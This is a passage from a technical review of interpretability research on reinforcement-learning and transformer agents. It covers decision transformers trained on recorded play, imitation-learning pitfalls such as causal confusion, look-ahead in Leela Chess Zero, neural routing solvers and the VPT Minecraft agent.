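x′ = γ(R̂) ⊙ x + β(R̂),

where a single linear layer calculates γ and β from the latest return. An analyst would know exactly where the request enters, and the attention patterns could not depend on it directly. But the design then passes x′ through an MLP to predict the action, so the residual stream no longer leads straight to the action scores.

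### Images bring the convolutions back

Like Chen and colleagues' Atari agents, Moodley and colleagues' agent has a convolutional encoder. Its encoder compresses each 72-by-128-pixel colour image into a single token, and the residual stream begins only after this step.

Direct logit attribution then gives one number for the whole image. In Bloom's one-layer agent, that number was easy to split by square because the embedding was linear. A convolutional encoder has non-linear steps, so the analyst faces the difficulty Turner described in the maze network. Methods such as integrated gradients and patching single channels still work, and Bloom expected integrated gradients to be "pretty doable". But the analyst would be using them on the part of the agent that detects the objects, and the transformer's advantages would apply only after that part.

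Cutting the image into patches and embedding each one linearly would avoid the convolutions. The transformer would then have to recognise objects in its own layers. An analyst could attribute that recognition to particular heads and MLPs, but would still have to explain how they do it.

Another option is to put a separate object detector in front of the agent. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) tested this with reinforcement-learning agents on Atari games. In Pong, an agent using detected objects could perform about as well as one given the true objects. In Boxing, the detector made too many mistakes and the agent played poorly. The detector gives the analyst readable inputs, but it is also a trained network that could need explaining when it fails.

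### Would an actor-critic network gain as much?

Symbolic input does not require a transformer. The actor-critic Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied receives an 8-by-8 board with seven symbolic entries per square, whereas Guez and colleagues' original agents received a small picture for each square. The symbolic board resembles MemoryDT's input, but the Sokoban network keeps each square's information in its own place, while MemoryDT adds everything into one vector. Symbolic input may therefore have helped analysts more with the Sokoban network, whose plans they could read square by square.

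Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, come closest to testing symbolic input on Bloom's first task. They trained small actor and critic networks with PPO on a 4-by-4 version of Dynamic Obstacles. The input was the position of each object relative to the agent. The actor had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and no residual stream. During training, they penalised connections between distant neurons and periodically moved neurons closer to those they were connected to.

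With a strong enough penalty, the actor split into two separate modules, one for moving left and right and one for moving up and down. Soligo and colleagues changed the network's weights to check what the modules did. The separated network is easy to understand, but the penalty also lowered the agent's success rate somewhat and made its actions depend more on the goal than on obstacles. The separation probably caused this, because a module that uses only how far an obstacle is to the left can't detect whether the obstacle is in the agent's row.

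The experiment shows that a small actor-critic network with symbolic input can be readable too. It doesn't measure how much the input helped, because Soligo and colleagues had no matching agent that used pixels. They also trained the network to be interpretable, as Bloom did.

Other studies support this. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the neurons of ordinary policy networks with logical rules about named inputs. In a lunar landing game, one neuron is active when the craft is high up or moving quickly sideways. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gave agents object-level inputs and found that one playing Pong relied on the position of the opponent's paddle. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the performance of this agent and of ordinary deep agents collapsed.

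Even exact attribution is possible without a transformer. Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient*, encode an observation as one long vector φ of length one and score each action a as

logit(a) = τ cₐ·φ,

where cₐ is a learned vector for the action and τ is a constant. For MiniGrid, φ is a rescaled sum of vectors for the contents of the squares, so an analyst could split each action's score by square. Masukawa and colleagues tested the agent's returns and its resistance to memory errors, but not how easy it is to interpret. The encoder is fixed, so this agent also has much less learned computation to explain than a deep network.

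A direct test would compare pixel and symbolic versions of both kinds of agent. Half of the necessary networks, the actor-critic ones, already exist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) trained PPO agents on Atari games from pixels and from lists of objects, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) made a similar comparison. Both measured how well the agents play and how they cope with changes to the game, but not how readable their networks are. The agents in the first paper also differ in architecture, since the pixel agent has a convolutional encoder and the object agent has an MLP.

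## What does training on recorded play do to the findings?

Both the input codes and the recordings affected what Bloom's first agent learned. A decision transformer learns to predict the moves in its dataset, whether or not they help with the task. If the recorded player had a pointless habit, copying it lowers the training loss. An analyst may then find a mechanism in the network that is real but has no use in the game.

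### Habits and returns

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what an agent of this kind would do with unlimited data. Let β(a|s) be how often the recorded players chose action a in state s, and let g be the requested return. The agent then chooses a with probability

π(a|s, g) = β(a|s) × P(g|s, a) / P(g|s),

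where P(g|s, a) is the probability that a recorded episode has return g after that action. Taking the logarithm of the ratio for two actions gives the logit difference:

log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(β(a)/β(b)) + log(P(g|s, a)/P(g|s, b)).

The term with β depends only on the players' habits and is the same for every request. If the players turned right three times as often as left, and both turns led to return g equally often, a perfect imitator would prefer right by log 3, about 1.1. An analyst could trace this preference to particular heads but would find no reason for it in the task.

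### Play saved during PPO training

For the first dataset, Joseph Bloom saved the trajectories that a PPO agent produced while it was learning. This was quicker than writing code to sample agents of varying quality, but it meant that the mix of behaviour in the dataset depended on how the training went.

The agent's tendency to travel clockwise probably came from the mix of episodes in its training data. Bloom guesses that the PPO agent succeeded by going clockwise, that training reinforced this behavior, and that clockwise episodes then dominated the dataset. Both heads and the MLP seem to contribute to the tendency.

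The dataset may also explain why the agent avoids walls when asked for a return of −1, even though hitting a wall would earn exactly that. In a hypothetical dataset, players facing a wall walk into it 0.1% of the time, which always gives −1. They turn away the other 99.9% of the time, and 10% of those episodes later end in −1 because of an obstacle. Among the episodes that end in −1, turning away is then about 100 times as common as hitting the wall, so an ideal imitator asked for −1 would be about 100 times as likely to turn away. Counting how the recorded −1 episodes ended would test this explanation.

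To check calibration, Bloom plotted the agent's average return against the return requested. Perfect calibration would give a straight line, but the curve was S-shaped. At a request of 0.3, for example, the agent tended to achieve closer to 0.8, a return much more common in the dataset. Obstacle avoidance begins at a request of about 0.2 to 0.3, so raising the request acts more to turn avoidance on than to increase the return gradually.

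A low positive return in this game means reaching the goal late. A commenter thought the agent could learn to arrive late on average, despite the random obstacles. Bloom agreed that it might with unlimited data, but pointed out that the dataset had few such episodes and that arriving at the wrong time probably added little to the training loss. An analyst can therefore study what makes the agent seek or avoid the goal, but the agent probably has no mechanism for timing its arrival.

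### Two players in one dataset

For MemoryDT, Bloom recorded 24,000 episodes of its teacher's play. A third used temperature 1 and the rest used temperature 5. The temperature T controls how random the choices are, by dividing each logit z before the softmax:

p(a) = exp(zₐ/T) / Σ_b exp(z_b/T).

An action whose logit is 5 higher than another's is about 148 times as probable at temperature 1 but only 2.7 times as probable at temperature 5. The high temperature made the teacher leave its usual route, and in some of these episodes it recovered.

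The teacher's training also included an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for spreading probability over several actions. According to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, the teacher exploited this bonus by taking useless actions that barely reduced its reward. Many of these actions ended up in the dataset, and MemoryDT learned to predict them. When the request is 0, it gives some probability to actions such as "drop" and "done", which do nothing for the task, but it never does so when the request is 0.90.

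This difference makes sense if the request is also evidence about the temperature. Suppose the teacher succeeded in 95% of its episodes at temperature 1 and 40% at temperature 5. Then 96% of failures would come from temperature 5, compared with 46% of successes, so a request for failure would mostly be a request for the more random player. An analyst who found a component that spreads out the action probabilities at a request of 0 might call it a mechanism for failing, when it represents how random the recorded player was.

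MemoryDT's calibration resembled the first agent's. The model distinguished success from failure but had not learned how the return depends on the time taken.

### When the request has little effect

Larger decision transformers can be poorly calibrated too. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* compares several variants on simulated robot tasks and finds large gaps between the requested and achieved returns. On HalfCheetah, a running task, changing the requested return had almost no effect on the achieved return. Varying the request would not help an analyst find circuits in such a model, so a calibration curve is worth plotting first.

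Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, tested the effect of missing data by removing high-return episodes from the training set. Their remedy, Doctor, generates several candidate actions, estimates the value of each, and takes the one whose estimate is closest to the requested return. It matched requested returns better than ordinary return-conditioned models, but an analyst would also have to explain the value estimates, since the final choice depends on them. Direct logit attribution could at most show where the candidates came from.

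### Luck in the return labels

In a random environment, a high return may reflect good luck instead of good play. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a game that has one safe action and two gambles, each of which makes up a third of the dataset. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the other never pays exactly 1. Among the recorded episodes with a return of 1, two thirds therefore used the safe action and one third used the first gamble. An agent that imitates these episodes earns

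2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

on average, although it could earn 1 every time.

More data does not help, because the agent already predicts the recorded choices correctly. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, Paster and colleagues found that the decision transformer did no better with all five million frames than with 5% of them, winning at most 57% of games. It won 81% when they removed the effect of luck by replacing each episode's return with the average return of similar play.

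Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a bound on the shortfall. Suppose each step departs from its usual outcome with probability at most ε, at least a share α of recorded episodes have the requested return, and an episode lasts H steps. If the request also falls by each reward received, the average return misses it by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H².

The bound is zero in a fully predictable game and grows when the requested return is rare. The obstacles in Bloom's first game move at random, so some recorded successes may have relied on an obstacle happening to move away. If a head makes the agent take a risky gap when a high return is requested, the network may be correctly representing what successful players did rather than underestimating the risk.

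None of this is specific to transformers. Paster and colleagues got similar results with MLPs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a small MLP that, given the same kind of request, matches the decision transformer on most of a standard set of locomotion tasks. An actor-critic network's convolutional layers would have the same problem if researchers trained them to imitate episodes labelled with returns.

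### Copying the previous action

An imitator can also predict the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from video showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict most braking from this light without detecting pedestrians, but when the network is driving, the light stays off until it brakes.

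"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduced the problem by adding the player's previous action to the screen in Atari games. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting held-out expert moves but worse at playing. The paper also cites earlier driving results with the same pattern.

| Input | Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
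| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis and blame feedback instead. A car that brakes by mistake receives "brake" as its previous action, predicts another "brake", and soon reaches situations the expert never faced. They argue that there is no hidden common cause in these experiments, because the network can see everything that influenced the expert, and that plain imitation would work with unlimited data covering every situation. They accept the causal account when the expert did use information that the imitator lacks.

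The problem persists in current robotics. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "standing hazard" and notes that each case has so far needed its own fix or costly expert help. It also affects transformers. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that a transformer robot policy generalised better when training also selected which parts of the observation it should use.

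Decision transformers take past actions as input. At the end of the corridor, MemoryDT nearly always goes forward after a turn, even when Bloom chose the turn and the network had rated the other direction higher. The network may be treating the turn as a sign that the player has already decided, or it may be responding to the new view. High accuracy on recorded episodes is consistent with both explanations, because in those episodes the view matches the player's turn. An analyst could test them by changing only the token for the turn and checking whether the network still goes forward.

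### Treating its own moves as evidence

Past actions cause a different problem when the recorded player knew something that the network cannot observe. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A network that sees only the expert's choices and their results learns that the chosen box always contains the prize. When the network makes the choice itself, it picks at random but still predicts the prize with certainty:

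P(prize | chosen box) = 1, but P(prize | do(chosen box)) = 1/2.

The "do" means that the network chose the box without the expert's knowledge. A probe applied after the choice could find a clear representation of the prize's location that is unrelated to where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem disappears when the observations reveal what the expert knew.

The network may also be unable to observe who is playing. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If the recorded players choose at random, starting with a diamond wins only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of winning episodes start with a heart. A network conditioned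 on winning would usually start with a heart too, although it would correctly continue with diamonds if it started with one. An analyst might mistake this cautious opening for an evaluation of the game, when it reflects how badly the recorded players played.

Further training on the network's own games reduces the problem. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of this training raised a decision transformer's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, counting a draw as half a win. Karwowski and Douglas (2025) prove in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* that this kind of training makes an agent's choices more consistent with its own later play and improves its return.

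In MemoryDT's dataset, the hidden fact about the player is the temperature. If a useless action is ten times as common at temperature 5 as at temperature 1, seeing one raises the odds of temperature 5 from 2:1 to 20:1. Bloom reports that pushing MemoryDT off its usual route seems to make it imitate the high-temperature player. One head in the first layer attends from actions to earlier actions, and Bloom suspects that this helped the network identify which player it was imitating during training.

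This complicates testing the agent by steering it to an unusual square, because doing so changes its position but also gives it evidence that the player is erratic. Bloom and Bailey's test with decoy objects largely avoided this problem, because the agent took its usual four steps down the corridor before they measured its preference.

### Situations missing from the recordings

Another possible explanation for MemoryDT's behaviour off its usual route is that the dataset contains too few off-route examples. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that an imitator has no information about the right action in a state the expert never visited, so its choice there is essentially arbitrary. Neural networks do generalise to new states, but the training loss does not measure what they do there.

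An agent trained on recorded play can accumulate small errors, because its actions affect what it sees next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from this difference between imitation and ordinary prediction. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps. If it always recovers, it makes about εT mistakes on average. If it makes a mistake at every step after the first one, the average is about εT²/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the totals are 0.1 and 5. Asking an expert what to do in the states the agent reaches can prevent this growth, but the agent then no longer learns from a fixed dataset.

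An agent may also fail to combine good moves from different recordings. Chen and colleagues' decision transformer found shortest paths after training on random walks, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned agents cannot combine recordings this way in general, even with unlimited data. An agent's success at combining moves in new ways in one game is therefore weak evidence that it has a general planning mechanism.

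Tests outside the dataset, such as Bloom and Bailey's decoys, can still reveal what a mechanism responds to, but they can't show that training favoured the resulting behaviour.

### Online training has its own artifacts

Both inherited habits in Bloom's models seem to have begun in online training. The PPO agent probably developed the clockwise route, and the entropy bonus encouraged MemoryDT's teacher to take useless actions. An analyst would have found the same habits in the teachers. The convolutional maze agent, which also trained online, learned to head for the top-right corner because the cheese was always near it.

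Because an online agent gathers its own data, early success with one route leads it to take that route more often and learn less about other routes. PPO normally discards each batch of play after a few updates, so an analyst who finds a strange preference in the trained network may have no record of the episodes that produced it.

A fixed dataset makes such preferences easier to investigate. An analyst can count how often the recorded players turned each way, change the recordings, and train the network again. Bloom made a change of this kind by over-sampling the last step of each episode. Bloom could test the explanation of the clockwise habit by adding a mirror image of every episode, with left and right turns swapped. If the habit disappeared, the recordings would be the likely cause. For MemoryDT, training only on the temperature 1 episodes would show which mechanisms depend on the more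 random player, although it would also remove many examples of recovery.

The dataset might explain why MemoryDT sometimes looks back at the instruction before choosing a target. The high-temperature episodes included detours, and the teacher may have looked back in some of them and then succeeded. Counting such episodes for each arrangement of the targets would be a simple first check.

### Imitating a player and pursuing a goal

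Bloom calls MemoryDT an "agent simulator" because it predicts how players of different quality would act. This also describes Bloom's first agent, which avoids obstacles only for some requested returns. A circuit for that behaviour explains how the network imitates careful play. The teacher that produced the recorded play may avoid obstacles differently. For example, it could estimate which moves are dangerous, while the network trained on its play only recognises views in which the teacher tended to turn. Claims about how the teacher works therefore need evidence from the teacher's network.

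Finding a circuit that steers the student to the goal also doesn't show that the student chooses actions because they lead there. A better test would make the recorded habit conflict with the goal. Bloom's first agent could start where the anticlockwise route is clearly shorter and the recordings contain few examples. If it still went clockwise when a high return was requested, habit would be the better explanation. If it took the shorter route, that would be some evidence that the network uses the goal's location to choose its path, and the analyst could then look for the components responsible.

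## Do the findings hold for transformers trained through their own play?

Bloom's decision transformers copied recordings of other agents, so they show little about transformers that improve through play. The best-studied candidate is the network inside the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela). Researchers have good evidence that this network looks several moves ahead. But Leela is only a partial test of online training, because its network also learns by imitation, in this case of an earlier Leela network helped by a search.

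### How Leela learns

The engine uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game. The network has a policy output and a value output on a shared body, as in an actor-critic network. At each position s in the search, the engine follows the move a with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, Q is the average value of the positions it led to, and c sets the policy's influence. The search therefore spends its time on moves that have turned out well and on recommended moves it has barely tried.

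Training pushes the policy towards the search's visit counts. If a move received 70 of 100 visits, its target probability is 0.7. The value output learns to predict whether the game ends in a win, a draw or a loss.

| | PPO actor-critic network | Leela's network |
|---|---|---|
| Who plays the training games | The current network | An earlier network with search |
| What the policy learns from | Whether its own actions led to more reward than the critic predicted | How often the search visited each move |
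| What the value output learns from | The return | The result of the game |
| Role of the value output during play | None | Guides the search |

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), confirms that the Leela network they studied learned from an earlier model's searches, not directly from its own play. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) says the same of BT4, a newer Leela network.

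Leela therefore resembles a decision transformer more than the term "self-play" suggests. But it isn't given a target return, and the moves it learns to copy were chosen by searching through possible continuations. Looking ahead would help a network predict those moves, which is a clear reason to expect training to favour it.

### A transformer without the simple sum

Jenner and colleagues' version has 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and, by their count, 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares is one token, and every token can attend to every other. A move is a pair of squares, and its logit is

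logit(from i to j) = S(xᵢ) · T(xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two squares' final vectors and S and T are small non-linear networks. The vectors of the other 62 squares can affect this logit only through earlier layers.

This layout is convenient, but the network lacks the simple sum that made Bloom's first agent easy to analyse. Most recent transformers normalise a copy of the residual stream before each component reads it. Leela normalises the stream itself after each component writes to it:

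x ← LayerNorm(2.34x + component's output).

Each layer has an attention step and an MLP, so this rescaling happens thirty times. An analyst can still write the final vector as a sum by holding all thirty scales fixed, but removing an early component may change every later scale. The logit still can't be split exactly, because the functions S and T are non-linear.

Leela's attention scores are also unusual because a module adds a term to each one based on the whole board. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the ordinary query-key score picks out important pieces and the added term picks out squares a rook's move away. Together they direct a rook's attention to a pinned knight. Someone who read only the query and key weights would miss the added term's part in this.

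Jenner and colleagues avoided these difficulties by using patching, ablation and probes. Their success shows that a transformer can be a good subject for analysis, but it does not support the claim that the residual sum makes it one.

### Evidence for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the one the player makes after the opponent's reply. From 900,000 puzzles on the chess site Lichess, they kept the 22,500 in which Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, while a much weaker network gave them at most 10% but could predict the opponent's reply.

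The selected puzzles are positions where look-ahead should be easiest to detect, so the results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary games. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The figure was 47% before filtering.

The original network also receives the seven previous positions. Inventing a plausible history for every edited position would have been hard, so the researchers fine-tuned the network to use only the current board. It kept its playing strength, and some heads they had already interpreted seemed to work as before.

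For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as moving one piece, that ruined the winning move without changing the weaker network's output much. They then copied one square's activations from the changed position into the original and measured the effect on the winning move's log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In layer 10, doing this for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the changed square and the first move's destination, the largest effect from any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

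In later layers, the first move's destination became the most important square. One head in layer 12 helps explain the shift because it often moves information there from the third move's destination. Zeroing the single attention weight between these two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. But the other weights mattered more when the opponent's reply didn't land on the first move's destination, so this head seems to specialise in sacrifices.

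Other heads attend between squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. Jenner and colleagues tested whether these heads compute the consequences of the third move. In longer puzzles, blocking the heads for the matching piece from reading the third move's destination lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's destination. If t is the square where the first move lands, the probe gives square y the probability

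softmax over y of (x_yᵀ Uᵀ V xₜ + c),

where U, V and c are learned. This has the same form as an attention score. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained network. The puzzles' forced replies made such accuracy possible.

Together, these tests show where Leela represents a future move and one route by which that representation affects its choice of current move. They don't explain how the network determines that the future move is good.

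### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes predicted the seventh move's destination with low accuracy, though still better than probes on an untrained network. The layer-12 head also carried information back from the fifth move, apparently responding to the same pattern of captures wherever it occurred in the line.

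The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The layer-12 head mattered most in lines ending in checkmate, and another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. An explanation based on the most striking head would therefore cover only part of Leela's look-ahead.

Cruz tested whether Leela compares different lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the other line's first move more likely. This is evidence that both lines affect the decision, although Cruz could not determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

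### Correct answers that the network overrides

Researchers found a larger problem when they examined puzzles that Leela gets wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out a move after every layer by zeroing the outputs of all later layers while keeping the normalisation steps. The resulting players' chess ratings rose with depth, from 609 after the first layer to 1,082 two thirds of the way through and 2,268 for the full network.

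In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and the look-ahead tests gave similar results on them. The third move's destination was again unusually important, and a probe identified it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

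The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used scores for features such as king safety from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish. If c is one of these scores, a layer's preference for it is

Σ_m π(m) × (c after move m − c before it),

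where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. Late layers did favour safer positions than earlier ones. When the researchers pushed the activations near the end of the network towards caring less about the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This supports their explanation, but the figure probably overstates how many correct answers were lost to the network's caution. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same edit also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward attacking moves, so making the network more aggressive can help even when there is no correct answer to recover. The edit also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

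Leela's training does not favor these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The network seems to have learned a preference that works in ordinary positions and applied it to rare ones where it is wrong.

### Why finding the mechanism was not enough

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, so the look-ahead mechanism and the final move always agreed. They therefore could not tell what would happen when something else in the network favoured a different move.

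In one forgotten puzzle, the network gave the correct move a probability of 5.8%, and zeroing the attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had identified reduced this to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore multiplied the move's odds by about six, but another move still had a higher probability. To predict which move the network would choose, an analyst would also need to know the strength of the competing influences.

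An exact sum over components would be useful here. Sandmann and colleagues narrowed down where the override happens by reading out the network at different points. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ahead after the last attention step, so the final MLP must often cause the override, though how it does so remains unexplained.

### Tracing one decision in a larger Leela

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined the computation of BT4, a 191-million-parameter model, in more detail. They approximated its MLPs with transcoders and its attention layers with a similar set of sparse features, each of which moves one kind of information between squares. They then connected the features that most affected a given move.

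In the main example, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 protects that square. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. Three attention features carried information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7, but blocking this route reduced the checkmating move's probability only to 23.4%. Copying a feature for "defended by an enemy rook" onto h7 reduced it to 9.3%.

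The most surprising influence was White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing the pawn from the board raised the probability of checkmate to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. This resembles the caution in the forgotten puzzles, but this is evidence from only one position.

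Across many positions, the two leading moves shared an average of 7% of their most influential features. That is well above the 0.17% expected by chance, but still low enough to suggest that Leela evaluates rival moves largely through separate features. The method produces a new diagram for each move in each position, so it doesn't yet explain in general how Leela chooses moves.

### Routing solvers trained in different ways

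*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, September 2026) compares three transformers that build a short round trip through a set of cities, one city at a time. Two of them, AM and POMO, learned by reinforcement learning from the routes they built themselves. AM's algorithm, REINFORCE, makes the choices in a route more likely when the route is shorter than a comparison route, so it needs no critic. The third, LEHD, learned from solutions by supervised training.

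Only LEHD showed clear signs of planning. Probes identified the city it would visit two steps later about 80% of the time and remained informative up to four or five steps ahead. For AM and POMO, accuracy fell sharply after the next step. Askari and colleagues also strengthened the representations of cities two to five steps along LEHD's second-choice route. This made LEHD more likely to take that route's first step, while random edits had little effect.

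AM and POMO instead each follow a fixed pattern. AM sweeps anticlockwise around its starting city and POMO clockwise, while both move back and forth between the edge and the middle of the map. These patterns are easy to describe, but the study does not identify which weights produce them.

AM and POMO process the current position in a single decoder layer, whereas LEHD uses six, so AM and POMO have much less room to work out future steps. This difference, rather than reinforcement learning, may be why their plans are less readable. Training data also had a strong effect. When Askari and colleagues retrained POMO on clustered cities, it began to sweep within each cluster before moving on. On clustered maps of 500 cities, retraining reduced the excess length of its routes over the best known from 43.5% to 24.7%. A fair test of the training method would also train LEHD's architecture by reinforcement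 learning.

### Transformers with an actor and a critic

Transformers trained online with actor-critic methods would be the most direct test, but researchers have barely studied their circuits. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent with a convolutional encoder, a four-layer transformer, and linear actor and critic heads. The paper uses two methods to highlight influential parts of the image and compares the resulting pictures by eye at five stages of training. These pictures can show which objects matter, but not how the transformer uses them.

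Older work has the same limitation. In their 2023 survey, Agarwal and colleagues describe the interpretability of transformer agents mostly in terms of attention heatmaps. No one appears to have published a circuit-level study of a gated transformer-XL agent or of a transformer that learned Sokoban with PPO. Bloom's software can already train small transformers with PPO, so a first study would not need new tools.

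### Leela and the Sokoban network

The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed did learn online, with an actor and a critic, and it has been explained in more depth than Leela.

| | Leela | Recurrent Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 100 million in the look-ahead studies | 1.29 million |
| Where it represents future moves | Mainly on the squares where pieces land | On the squares that the agent and boxes will leave |
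| How that information spreads | Through attention heads, one of them traced to a single weight between two squares | Through filters that lengthen a route square by square |
| How it chooses between options | Partly known, with late layers favouring caution | Stronger routes suppress weaker ones |
| Deepest evidence | Interventions on activations and sparse features | The network's weights, supported by interventions |

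This counts against a general advantage for transformers, but Leela is also about 80 times larger than the Sokoban network and plays a more complicated game. The Sokoban network applies the same filters repeatedly, while Leela has different weights in each of its 15 layers.

The two networks also use their intermediate results differently. Bush and colleagues suspect that most mistakes in the Sokoban agent's decoded plans are unfinished steps that later computation can correct. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, later computation replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. So a decoded plan is a better guide to behaviour in some networks than in others.

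### Transformer, token layout or training?

The best-supported explanation for what researchers could interpret is the layout of the representation. Leela and the Sokoban network both store information square by square, so researchers could guess where to look for a future move and then test the guess. A transformer doesn't have to use this layout. Monroe and colleagues note that the chess model Maia-2 uses the channels of a convolutional network as its tokens, so its attention weights connect channels rather than squares.

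Attention made it easier to locate a route through the network, though not to explain what the network computes along it. Jenner and colleagues could cut the connection between two distant squares by changing one number, whereas a convolutional network has no single connection of this kind.

The effect of training is still unclear, because Leela was trained to copy a search and the routing solvers differ from it in architecture as well as training. Other versions of Leela are convolutional, so they offer a better comparison. Researchers could train a strong convolutional version on the same search records as the transformer and patch the square where the third move lands. If patching had a similar effect in both networks, the board-shaped layout would explain better than attention why Leela's future moves are so easy to find.

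## Do the findings hold for large agents built on video, vision or language models?

Most of the agents described so far choose from a short list of moves on a board or grid. Larger agents use a keyboard and mouse, control a robot arm or call software tools. Nearly all of them contain a transformer, so analysts can still patch the residual stream and search it for meaningful directions. But splitting an action's logit among the components, which Turner missed being able to do in the maze network, requires the action to have a single logit. Some large agents choose actions without computing logits for them, and others spread each action over many tokens.

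### A Minecraft agent with six seconds of memory

VPT (Video PreTraining) is a 250-million-parameter agent that plays Minecraft from screen images, using the same keys and mouse movements as a person. A convolutional encoder turns each image into one token for a four-layer transformer with 16 attention heads per layer. VPT first learned to imitate human play from 70,000 hours of video that another model had labelled with predicted key presses. It was then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. It makes an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes and a diamond one in about 2%.

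In *Mining the Diamond Miner* (2023), Sonia Joseph and colleagues looked for heads that control particular actions by replacing each head's output with its average, one head at a time. One head in the first layer strongly affected the logit difference between attacking and not attacking, and the agent chops trees and mines by attacking. But removing this head did not markedly affect how well the agent completed its tasks, whereas removing one head from Bloom's one-layer agent made it walk into obstacles.

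Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) ran a finer test in *Interpretability in Action* that helps to explain the difference. They recorded 300 frames of play and, for every frame, zeroed each of the heads' 8,192 output numbers in turn. In the first layer, the most influential numbers came from the head that the earlier study had found. But zeroing any single number made no meaningful difference when the agent was nearly certain what to do. For example, the probability of attacking is often above 99.99% when a tree is straight ahead.

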